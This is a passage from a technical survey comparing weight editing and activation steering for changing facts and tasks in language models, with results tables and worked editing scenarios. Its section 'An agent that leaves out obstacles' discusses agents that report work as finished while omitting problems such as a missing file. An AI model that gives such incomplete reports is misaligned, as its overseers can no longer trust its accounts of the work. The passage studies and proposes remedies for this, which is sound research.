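strengthens whatever W already writes along d, and a negative a weakens it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) use this update in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* to make models answer more briefly. Adding a fixed vector doesn't fit into a weight matrix in the same way, because the matrix can only multiply its input. A bias term could hold the vector but would add it at every token, whereas editors often add a function vector only at the last one.

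### Steer2Edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit, and by how much. For each layer, they compare average outputs on responses that show a behaviour with those on responses that don't. The difference is the steering vector v. Each head or neuron with output weights W then gets a rank-one change:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top v}{\lVert W^\top v\rVert}$$

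where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. ROME's update has the same form, a column multiplied by a row, but ROME chooses the column to produce a new value for one subject. Here, substituting k̂ gives

$$\hat v^\top (W+\Delta W)\,h = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}\right)\hat v^\top W h$$

for any input h. The edit therefore rescales what the component already writes along v and leaves the rest of its output unchanged.

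The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input:

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho\,(1-\alpha)}$$

The settings ρ and α control the size of the edits and how many components are edited. With ρ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a head with g = 0.45 gets λ = 2, one with g = −0.30 gets λ = −1, and one with g = 0.10 gets no edit. The calculation requires no training, though Sun and colleagues search for good settings on separate data.

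The refusal tests used harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives percentages for Llama 2 7B. General accuracy is the average over tests of mathematics, programming and common sense. ITI steers chosen attention heads, and AUSteer rescales chosen activations.

| Method | Medium | Refusals | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
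| None | n/a | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| ITI | Activations | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| AUSteer, balanced settings | Activations | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| AUSteer, most refusals | Activations | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Steer2Edit | Weights | 88.2 | 28.0 |

Steer2Edit had the best combination of refusals and general accuracy, but it still lowered the model's accuracy by about a fifth. The loss varied between models. In Llama 2 70B, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0% while general accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that also processes images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and accuracy barely changed.

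Each method also selected its own components, so this doesn't establish that weights are a better place than activations to edit behaviour, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A fair test would use the same heads and neurons for weight and activation edits.

AlphaEdit's failure is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the method's null-space constraint, which keeps an edit from affecting protected inputs. But they also applied AlphaEdit to one feed-forward layer, while their tests suggest that refusal depends mainly on attention heads. *AlphaSteer* (2025) uses the same kind of constraint when steering activations towards refusal, so that the steering changes almost nothing on harmless prompts. The constraint can therefore protect other behaviour whether the edit is made to weights or activations.

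### Switching a direction on only in context

A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds its column of output weights to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. If an editor adds a steering direction to that column, the direction enters the residual stream only when the neuron is active. *Scalpel and Brush* (November 2026) describes an edit of this kind. An AI agent had to make Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write solutions to differential equations in the notation used in a set of reference answers.

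In one run, the agent found 85 neurons in layer 27 whose combined activity showed that the model was about to choose whether to write a brace. It then changed their columns by

$$\Delta W_j = c_j\,u, \qquad \text{which adds}\quad \Big(\sum_j c_j\,a_j\Big)\,u$$

to the layer's output. The direction u makes the braced notation more likely, aⱼ is the activity of neuron j, and the weights cⱼ make the sum large mainly when the choice is about to come up. The detector gave a false alarm in only 0.3% of other contexts.

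The edit raised the notation score from 0.36 to 0.88 on one type of equation and from 0.46 to 0.55 on another. Random edits of similar size had almost no effect, and asking for the notation in the prompt didn't work either. The edit hardly changed the share of correct solutions, which went from 92% to 96% on the first type and from 88% to 84% on the second, with 50 problems of each.

How selective such an edit can be depends on when the chosen neurons are active. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a model whose units are usually either fully on or fully off. In its deep layers, edits were 50 to 184 times more local than edits to ordinary neurons. A single unit could also limit an edit to cases where two conditions were both met. This method can't be applied to existing models because a model has to be trained this way from the start.

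### Editing a fact by steering

To change a model's answer for the capital of France from Paris to Rome with SAKE, Scialanga and colleagues would collect about 100 wordings of the fact and, for some tests, statements that follow from it. They would record the model's last-layer activation for each prompt, then record it again after adding an instruction that makes the unedited model give the new answer, such as "Do not mention Paris. Repeat this sentence: The capital of France is Rome."

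From these two sets of activations, SAKE computes a map m(h) = Ah + b that gives the old set the average and spread of the new one. With a single number per activation, the map would be

$$m(h) = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\,(h - \mu_s)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, s marks the old set and t the new one. If the old activations average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the new ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes 10.5. The map carries edits over to rewordings much better than a fixed vector does. On GPT-2 XL, adding only the difference between the averages worked on 35% of rewordings, and the full map on 85%.

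SAKE's scope detector represents each new prompt as a vector and measures its distance from the centre of the edit's example prompts. SAKE applies the map only if the distance is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more rewordings but also more unrelated prompts.

Cao and colleagues propose a related method, MEGA, which uses the same detector. They compared each layer's contributions before and after successful edits with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and prompting. In each case, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to the new answer. MEGA therefore steers the attention pathway across these layers, for example layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48, whereas SAKE acts only at the end. The table shows their results for 120 single CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, in per cent. The last two columns give the share of new answers the model kept when the prompt cast doubt on them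 or suggested the old ones.

| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Unrelated answers | Doubt | Old answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 81 | 91 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 83 | 94 | 12 | 54 |
| SAKE | 98 | 83 | 84 | 92 | 96 |
| MEGA | 99 | 91 | 89 | 100 | 97 |

Steering was far more resistant to doubt, probably because it acts after the model has done much or all of its processing of the doubtful prompt. Scialanga and colleagues found that even a fixed steering vector kept the new answer in at least 80% of such tests, so the advantage doesn't depend on SAKE's map. This resistance could also be a weakness, because a detector based on distance might treat "The capital of France is not" as a match and make the model answer "Rome".

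Weight edits did slightly better at preserving unrelated answers in Llama 2. Scialanga and colleagues found a wider gap over 2,000 edits, where ROME scored 93.5% and SAKE scored 85.6%. MEMIT scored only 74.4%, but the comparison was unfair because MEMIT had to make all 2,000 edits at once, while ROME started from a fresh model each time.

Steering's advantage is smaller on facts that follow from an edit. Cao and colleagues also tested 120 edits from the popular part of RippleEdits. The two middle columns cover questions that use the edited fact as the first or second step.

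| Model and method | Edited fact | First step | Second step | Aliases | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96 | 22 | 0 | 53 | 27 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 55 | 24 | 0 | 22 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 45 | 60 | 35 | 70 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 80 | 28 | 45 | 64 | 32 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 98 | 18 | 3 | 79 | 41 |
| Llama 2, SAKE | 47 | 13 | 24 | 63 | 48 |
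| Llama 2, MEGA | 82 | 7 | 25 | 64 | 33 |

On average over the five measures, steering did better on GPT-2 XL and weight editing did better on Llama 2. The choice between editing weights and editing activations makes the clearest difference on questions where the edited fact is the second step. ROME and MEMIT almost always failed these, as expected if the model looks up the fact only after the edited layers. Steering in late layers avoids that problem. The extra example prompts don't seem to explain the difference, because MEMIT still scored 0% on these questions in GPT-2 XL when Scialanga and colleagues gave it ten prompts about consequences of each edit.

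The steering scores may be somewhat optimistic, since Cao and colleagues report the best layer range for each model and dataset. Scialanga and colleagues measured 44% for SAKE on first-step questions in Llama 2, compared with 13% here, but the two studies used different edits and example prompts.

### What changes with the medium

An editor can undo steering by switching it off, but Scialanga and colleagues say that a particular ROME or MEMIT edit can't easily be undone, and that editing the old answer back in can damage the model. However, an editor who saves the weight change can subtract it later. For one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, this means saving a column of 1,600 numbers and a row of 6,400. Subtracting the change restores the original weights if no other edits followed. Any later edits were computed for a model that still contained the first, so they may no longer work as intended.

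An edited weight matrix takes no longer to use than the original. Steering adds computation whenever the model runs, and *WAQS* (2026) points out that it adds more if the method must recompute the direction for every token. SAKE also needs a separate map for each fact. Stored in full, a map for Llama 2 7B has about 16.8 million numbers, so 400 maps would take about as much space as the model.

Weight edits remain in a model when someone copies it or trains it further, but their effects may not last. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models to make them prefer brevity, which cut the average answer from 108 to 61 tokens. After they fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, three stayed brief, but one, SOLAR 10.7B, went from 72 tokens back up to 128, slightly above its original length. In all five models, fine-tuning had reversed at most 0.1% of the edit's change along the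 brevity direction. The original behaviour can therefore return while the edit is still in the weights, so inspecting the weights isn't enough to show that the edit works.

Fine-tuning can erase fact edits in the weights too. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 on unrelated data cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 93.2% to 50.5% in the worst case. According to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), edited facts are more likely to be lost than the model's original knowledge, about 80% of which survives. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible, because an editor can recompute the steering vector after fine-tuning.

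Successive weight edits change the same matrices, so their side effects can build up whether they target facts or tasks. Steering leaves the weights intact, but its errors can also add up. If each of 1,000 scope detectors independently fired on 0.1% of unrelated prompts, 63% of those prompts would trigger at least one edit. Cao and colleagues tested mainly single edits and leave making large numbers of edits as an open problem.

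### What stays with the target

A fact edit needs a way to detect its subject, whether it changes the weights or the activations. ROME uses the subject's key, and SAKE uses distance from example prompts. Both can wrongly apply the edit to a similar prompt. A task edit has to work on many subjects, so if it has a trigger, the trigger must detect a situation, such as the point where the model chooses its notation.

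An edit to a fact should also change the facts that follow from it. Making the edit outside the weights helped with some of these consequences, but no method in the RippleEdits comparison exceeded 60% accuracy on either kind of two-step question. Poor generalization to consequences is therefore not just a side effect of editing weights.

How widely an edit must spread depends on the behaviour, so "task" is too broad a category to predict how localized an edit can be. Steer2Edit worked best for refusal and truthfulness when it changed a few attention heads, but it had to change many neurons across many layers to shorten a model's reasoning.

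Whether an edit can teach a model something new seems to depend mainly on whether the edit is trained, not on whether it targets a task or a fact, or changes weights or activations. Function vectors and Steer2Edit reuse what the model already computes. Weight task vectors come from fine-tuning, which raised the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on the eight image tasks from 64.8% to 94.0%. Adila and colleagues also trained steering edits, which adjust the activation differently for each input. These edits came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

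## Choosing the target for the change you want

An editor needs more than one wrong answer to decide whether to edit a fact or the task. Naming capitals is a single task that draws on nearly two hundred facts. If a model answers that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul, it may have stored one wrong fact, or it may be naming each country's largest city. Asking it for the capital of Brazil would help to distinguish the two. "Brasília" would suggest a wrong fact about Turkey, while "São Paulo" would suggest that the model is performing the wrong task.

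### What each edit replaces

In *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Wang and Xu (2025) looked for the activations that carry each part of a recalled fact in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each. They used causal tracing on prompts such as "The capital of France is", adding noise to the subject, the relation or both. They then replaced the activations for each part with those for the same part from another prompt. The table shows how often, when recalling capitals, the model gave the answer it would have given if the words had been changed instead.

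| Part | Where it is | Model followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("France") | Subject tokens, layers 0–14 | 97.1% |
| Relation ("capital") | Relation tokens, layers 0–10 | 93.6% |
| Answer ("Paris") | Last token, layers 15–31 | 100.0% |

The subject and relation swaps start at the lowest layer, where an activation represents little more than the word at that position. The swaps are therefore close to rewriting the prompt, so their high accuracies are less surprising. Still, separating the subject, relation and answer helps to show what each edit changes. ROME leaves the words "France" and "capital" alone and changes what the model adds at the subject's last token. A function vector supplies the relation. SAKE changes the answer near the end, after the model has combined the subject and relation.

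Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a simple formula can describe how the model combines them. For each relation r, they approximated everything between the subject's vector s in a middle layer and the final vector o by

$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

They estimated the matrix W_r and the vector b_r from eight examples. The factor β corrects the scale. For 48% of the 47 relations they tested in GPT-J, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. A simpler formula that only added a fixed vector to s did worse. This fits the evidence that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers instead of carrying the answer.

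In this notation, a fact edit adds a change δ to s for one subject, and a task edit replaces W_r and b_r with those of another relation. After a fact edit, the model computes

$$\beta W_r(s+\delta) + b_r = (\beta W_r s + b_r) + \beta W_r\delta$$

The last term should turn "Paris" into "Rome" when r is the capital. For any other relation q, such as the country's language, the answer shifts by βW_qδ, which should be close to zero. ROME's search for the new value does little to keep this shift small, since the only other prompt on which it penalizes changes is "France is a".

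### Both edits at once

Suppose an editor uses ROME to change the model's stored capital of France to Rome, then gives the model only the word "France" and adds the country-to-capital function vector. Given how the two methods work, the model should answer "Rome". In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 and the function vector enters at layer 9, so δ is already in the residual stream when later layers retrieve the capital.

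No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest evidence comes from Mohapatra and Bassett, whose task edit made two models answer about a different fact, whatever that fact was. But those facts were in the prompt, not the weights.

The model might still answer "Paris", for several reasons:

- **The edit may not fully apply.** With no text before it, "France" may have a different key from the averaged one that ROME edited. If the update applies at only half strength to that key, the model gets only half of δ.
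- **The function vector may favour the old answer.** "Paris" is among the words that GPT-J's capitals vector favours most.
- **The vector may lead the model to recall the fact by another route.** An edit made with a complete sentence might not affect that route.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) gives some reason to take the last possibility seriously. The study covers the same facts in formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. It looks at points in OLMo 3 7B's training when the model could recall a fact in one format and was competent at a second format. In 47.9% of the testable cases, the model still failed on that fact in the second format.

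They also searched OLMo 2 7B for attention heads and neurons needed for one fact in one format. For countries' official languages, removing these components cut accuracy by 29 to 89% in that format, while accuracy on other facts and in other formats fell by no more than 8%. However, they searched for components with this property, and some of these components may only read out a fact for one format without storing it. An edit at the subject could therefore reach several formats.

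A test of the combined edit could work as follows:

1. Divide the countries into two groups. Build the function vector from the first group, and take both the edited countries and their false capitals from the second, so that neither the old nor the new answer comes from the vector's examples.
2. Check that the vector makes the unedited GPT-J name the right capital from the country's name alone.
3. Edit one country at a time with ROME, starting from a fresh copy of the model. Keep the edits that make the model write the new capital in an ordinary sentence.
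4. Add the vector at a layer and strength chosen in advance, and count how often the model gives the new capital, the old one or something else.

If the two edits combine freely, the model should give the new capital for nearly all the countries that pass steps 2 and 3. The other rows in this table help interpret the result for France.

| Input to the edited model | Expected answer | What a different answer would suggest |
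|---|---|---|
| "France" with the capitals vector | Rome | "Paris": the edit didn't carry over |
| "France" with examples of other capitals, no vector | Rome | "Paris": the vector isn't the problem |
| "France" with a vector for a country's language | French | "Rome" or "Italian": the edit ignores the relation |
| "France" with no vector | Much the same as before | "Rome": the name alone triggers the new answer |
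| "Japan" with the capitals vector | Tokyo | "Rome": the edit leaks to other countries |

Another useful test would be the reverse direction, adding a capital-to-country vector to "Rome". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* describes a similar case.

In that 2024 paper, a model edited with ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy. The paper counts this as a failure of symmetry, but the answer is defensible because the edit did not specify that Rome was no longer Italy's capital.

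The order of the layers also matters. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18 of 48, while a function vector added a third of the way through would enter at about layer 16. If the whole prompt is "France", the vector would change the key that the edited layer receives. One could avoid this by putting a colon after "France" and adding the vector at the colon.

### Five decisions

The table gives a choice for each of five common problems.

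| Problem | Target | Medium | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated office-holder | Fact | Retrieved text, or weights if retrieval isn't possible | Related answers still assume the old holder |
| Private address to remove | Fact | Weights, with a filter on the output | The address comes back in another format |
| Answers must be in Spanish | Task | Instruction, then fine-tuning or steering | The wrong language, or translated names and code |
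| Model reads the wrong field of a form | Task | Instruction, then activations | Errors on forms it used to read correctly |
| Agent leaves out obstacles | Task (reporting) | Tool log and required report section, then training | A tidy report without the obstacle that mattered |

### An outdated office-holder

*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) represents a change of president as replacing "Biden" with "Trump" in the triple (USA, has president, Biden). ROME's edits work in only one direction, but people also ask about this kind of fact starting from the person. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) edits a fact of this type with Emmanuel Macron as the subject and the country as the answer. A full update would therefore need at least three edits, one each for the country's president, the new president's office and the former president's office.

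A model can use a dated sentence retrieved into the prompt to answer all three questions, and the sentence is easy to replace after the next election. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that retrieves examples introducing the new fact and examples of related facts that should stay the same, using fewer of them for simple edits.

Stating the new fact in the prompt may not be enough to change the model's answer. Wang and Xu tested 3,000 made-up facts, each stated in the prompt as a plain sentence, and the new answer became more likely than the old one only 17.1% of the time. Replacing the activation just before the new answer in that sentence raised the rate to 66.4%. Cohen and colleagues had much more success with prompts beginning "Imagine that", so the wording is worth testing.

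If the model has to work without retrieved text, the editor can change the weights. The editor should then check all three directions and questions that use the new fact as their second step, which ROME and MEMIT almost always fail. These checks should be repeated after every later batch of edits. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) gives examples in which a batch of unrelated updates brought the old fact back.

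### A private address to remove

A model edited to protect a private address should give no address, because a false one might belong to somebody else. Steering and instructions leave the address in the weights, so they offer little protection if other people can download the model.

Editing a model's weights may not completely remove information. Sakarvadia's master's thesis, *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), cites two studies in which researchers recovered sensitive information from edited models. Experiments by Elhelo and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the components for one format cut the model's accuracy at identifying landmarks' countries by 20 to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned first.

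A model can also contain information that it doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues used prompts that led GPT-J to give wrong answers, for example by stating twice that England's capital is Oslo. The model's top answer was right on 2% of these prompts. When they took the subject's activation and applied their formula for the relation to it, the right answer came first 54% of the time and was among the top three 71% of the time.

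This lens could help check whether an address has been erased, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that it is gone. No linear method the researchers tried matched more than 6% of GPT-J's answers about company CEOs, even though the model named 69 CEOs correctly. They suspect this is because there are so many possible answers, which is also true of addresses.

The lookup layers that Guo and colleagues identified are a sensible place to edit, because retraining brought back fewer of the old answers after edits there. The editor should then test the edit by asking for the address in several formats, asking who lives there, letting the model reason before it answers, and briefly retraining a copy on other people's addresses. In the meantime, a filter can block the exact address, but not a description of the house. The surest remedy is to train a model on data that doesn't include the address.

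### Answers in Spanish

Making a model answer in Spanish affects every answer, so no reasonable number of fact edits would do it. If the model can already write Spanish, the change only has to select that language, so a plain instruction is the first thing to try. If the model drifts back into English during long conversations, fine-tuning on Spanish replies is the more permanent option.

Steering is also possible, but a function vector built from English-Spanish word pairs is a poor choice because such vectors raised the probability of translations in several languages at once. A better candidate is the average difference in activations between Spanish and English answers to the same questions, added at every generated token.

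The checks should cover answers of several paragraphs, and include code, names and quotations that the model should leave unchanged. They should also include harmful requests, because steering one behaviour often changes others. Factual accuracy should be compared with that of the unedited model answering in Spanish. As Elhelo and colleagues note, researchers haven't settled whether models store facts separately for each language, so some errors may not be caused by the edit.

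### The wrong field of a form

Suppose a model gives the billing address from an order form when the user asked for the delivery address. Both addresses are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall either. It is probably reading the wrong one.

If the form lists a new address for a well-known company, the model may be repeating an old one from training. Testing the model first on a form with invented companies and addresses can check for this. If the errors disappear, a stored fact was probably overriding the form.

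For a reading error, the editor should first make the instruction more explicit, then consider an activation edit like Mohapatra and Bassett's. They tested their edit on prompts with made-up names that hadn't appeared in the prompts used to build it, and with the numbered facts in two different orders. The edit worked on all of the test prompts, so it followed the number attached to a fact rather than the fact's place in the list. An edit for reading forms needs to do the same, because a form's fields may move.

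The experiment shows that an edit can switch a model between two fields, but not that it can repair a model that sometimes reads the wrong one. If a model misreads one form in ten, an edit that always switches fields would fix that form and break the other nine. The editor therefore needs a reliable way to tell when the model is about to misread a form, and should test the edit on forms the model already reads correctly. It would also be useful to test the edit on forms with a missing field and on questions about a third field.

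### An agent that leaves out obstacles

An agent might report that a job is finished without mentioning that a file was missing. If its own record of the work shows that the file was missing, the agent already has the information, so there is no stored fact to correct.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between information and action. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way.

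Adding a steering vector for a particular move made the agent choose that move next 3.6% of the time, the same as adding a random vector of equal length. Replacing the whole activation over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with one from another decision worked 20.8% of the time at the best layer. Adding a sentence to the reasoning calling the agent's second choice correct worked every time when the agent gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases.

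The comparison concerns choosing a move rather than reporting honestly, and it favours text because the added sentence states the answer outright. It still gives an editor reason to start with the text the agent works from. The simplest step is to have the software that runs the agent's tools attach its own list of errors to the report, which doesn't involve the model. The agent can then explain each error in a required section on obstacles.

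Editing a model's weights can reduce an unwanted tendency, but it sometimes weakens other abilities. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to compute weight changes that make a model less inclined to prefer stereotyped sentences. In Llama 3 8B, the share of gender examples where the model preferred the stereotype fell from 72.3% to 49.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. But the share of comparisons in which it preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one fell by 13.4 points, and its accuracy on a reading test fell from 70.0% to 65.2%.

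The editor can test the agent by planting obstacles of varying importance and counting how many it reports. Some runs should have no obstacles, to catch an agent that invents them. The planted obstacles should also differ from those used in training, because an agent might learn to report only the kinds it was trained on, such as missing files.

### From tasks to goals

An agent's goal differs from a task such as translation because many different actions can serve the goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to redirect a goal in a network with 3.5 million parameters. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

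About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels have activations that follow the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often sent the network to the matching point in the maze, but this worked less well for targets far from the usual path to the corner.

They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. These scores don't measure how often the network reached the target. At a constant probability of 0.647 per move, the network would make ten correct moves in a row only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695, 2.6% of the time, although it could also reach the target by a detour. Placing real cheese at the target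 worked better than either edit.

Another test replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

It isn't clear that these edits changed a goal. The network may have kept the goal of reaching the cheese while the edits changed where it located the cheese, which would make them closer to fact edits. In the same study, subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which supports this reading.

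A vector for the top-right corner is a better candidate for a goal edit. Adding it made the network more likely to head for the corner, even though the cheese stayed where it was. But the vector comes from comparing a maze with a version that has an open path further into the corner, so it might also represent the existence of that path. Subtracting it also didn't make the network less likely to go there.

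Language-model agents raise the same difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that when gpt-oss-20b navigates a grid, its activations contain its own position, the goal's position, and plans for several moves ahead. After the model had reasoned, the activations were more narrowly about the next move. But the goal's position is information about the world, and reading it from the activations doesn't give an editor control over what the agent pursues. The paper leaves more complex environments, closer to real agents' work, for future research.

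### Aims held over long work

Most tests of function vectors cover only one word of output. An edit that changes a model's aim has to keep working over thousands of words, many of them written by the model itself, and despite tool results that may conflict with that aim. Small error rates matter more over that length. If an edit leads to the right choice 98% of the time and one wrong choice ruins the job, the chance of completing 100 independent steps is about 13%. A real agent can sometimes notice a mistake and recover, but one-word tests don't measure that either.

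They also can't distinguish an aim from a habit. A vector that makes an agent mention missing files might represent the aim of keeping the user informed, or only a tendency to write about files. To tell which, an editor could block the agent's usual way of reporting and see whether it finds another. The editor could also switch the vector off halfway through a job. If the agent returns to its old behaviour at once, the edit was affecting each step separately. If the new behaviour continues, the cause may still be the text the agent has already written, so the test should include a run in which the agent continues from a neutral summary of its work.
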